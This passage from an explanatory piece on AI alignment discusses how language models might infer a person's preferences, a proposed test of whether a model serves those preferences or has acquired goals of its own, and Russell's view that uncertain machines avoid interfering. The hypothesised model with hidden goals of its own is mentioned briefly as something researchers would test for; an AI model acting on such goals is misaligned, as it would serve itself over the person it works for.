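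A language model could supply the 70 percent figure, because its training text includes much about people who try to give things up. The designers have to supply the rest, including the rule that the payoffs are Harriet's. They could use the language model as an adviser to a separate system that makes this calculation, much as Drexler proposed, or train the model itself to behave as if it were making the calculation.

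There is a little evidence that training can help. The best examples in Kutasov and colleagues' practice dilemmas came from a model instructed to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. Because the instructions combined several ideas, the one about uncertainty may not have been what helped. A model could also learn to write about its doubts without becoming more likely to ask when the stakes are high.

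Researchers could test whether a model serves human preferences or has acquired its own by giving it Harriet's diary and telling it to work for Harriet in some trials and for a coffee company in others. If the model treats the diary as evidence about her, its estimate of what she wants should be the same in both cases, even though its actions may differ. When it works for Harriet, it should ask her more often when a mistake would harm her more, and less often when her answer is more obvious. It should also accept her refusal, even if everything it has read suggests she would agree.

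Russell expects that machines will always be considerably uncertain about human preferences, partly because people don't know what they would want in many situations they have never experienced. In his model, a robot that is unsure what people prefer about some part of the world avoids interfering with it.
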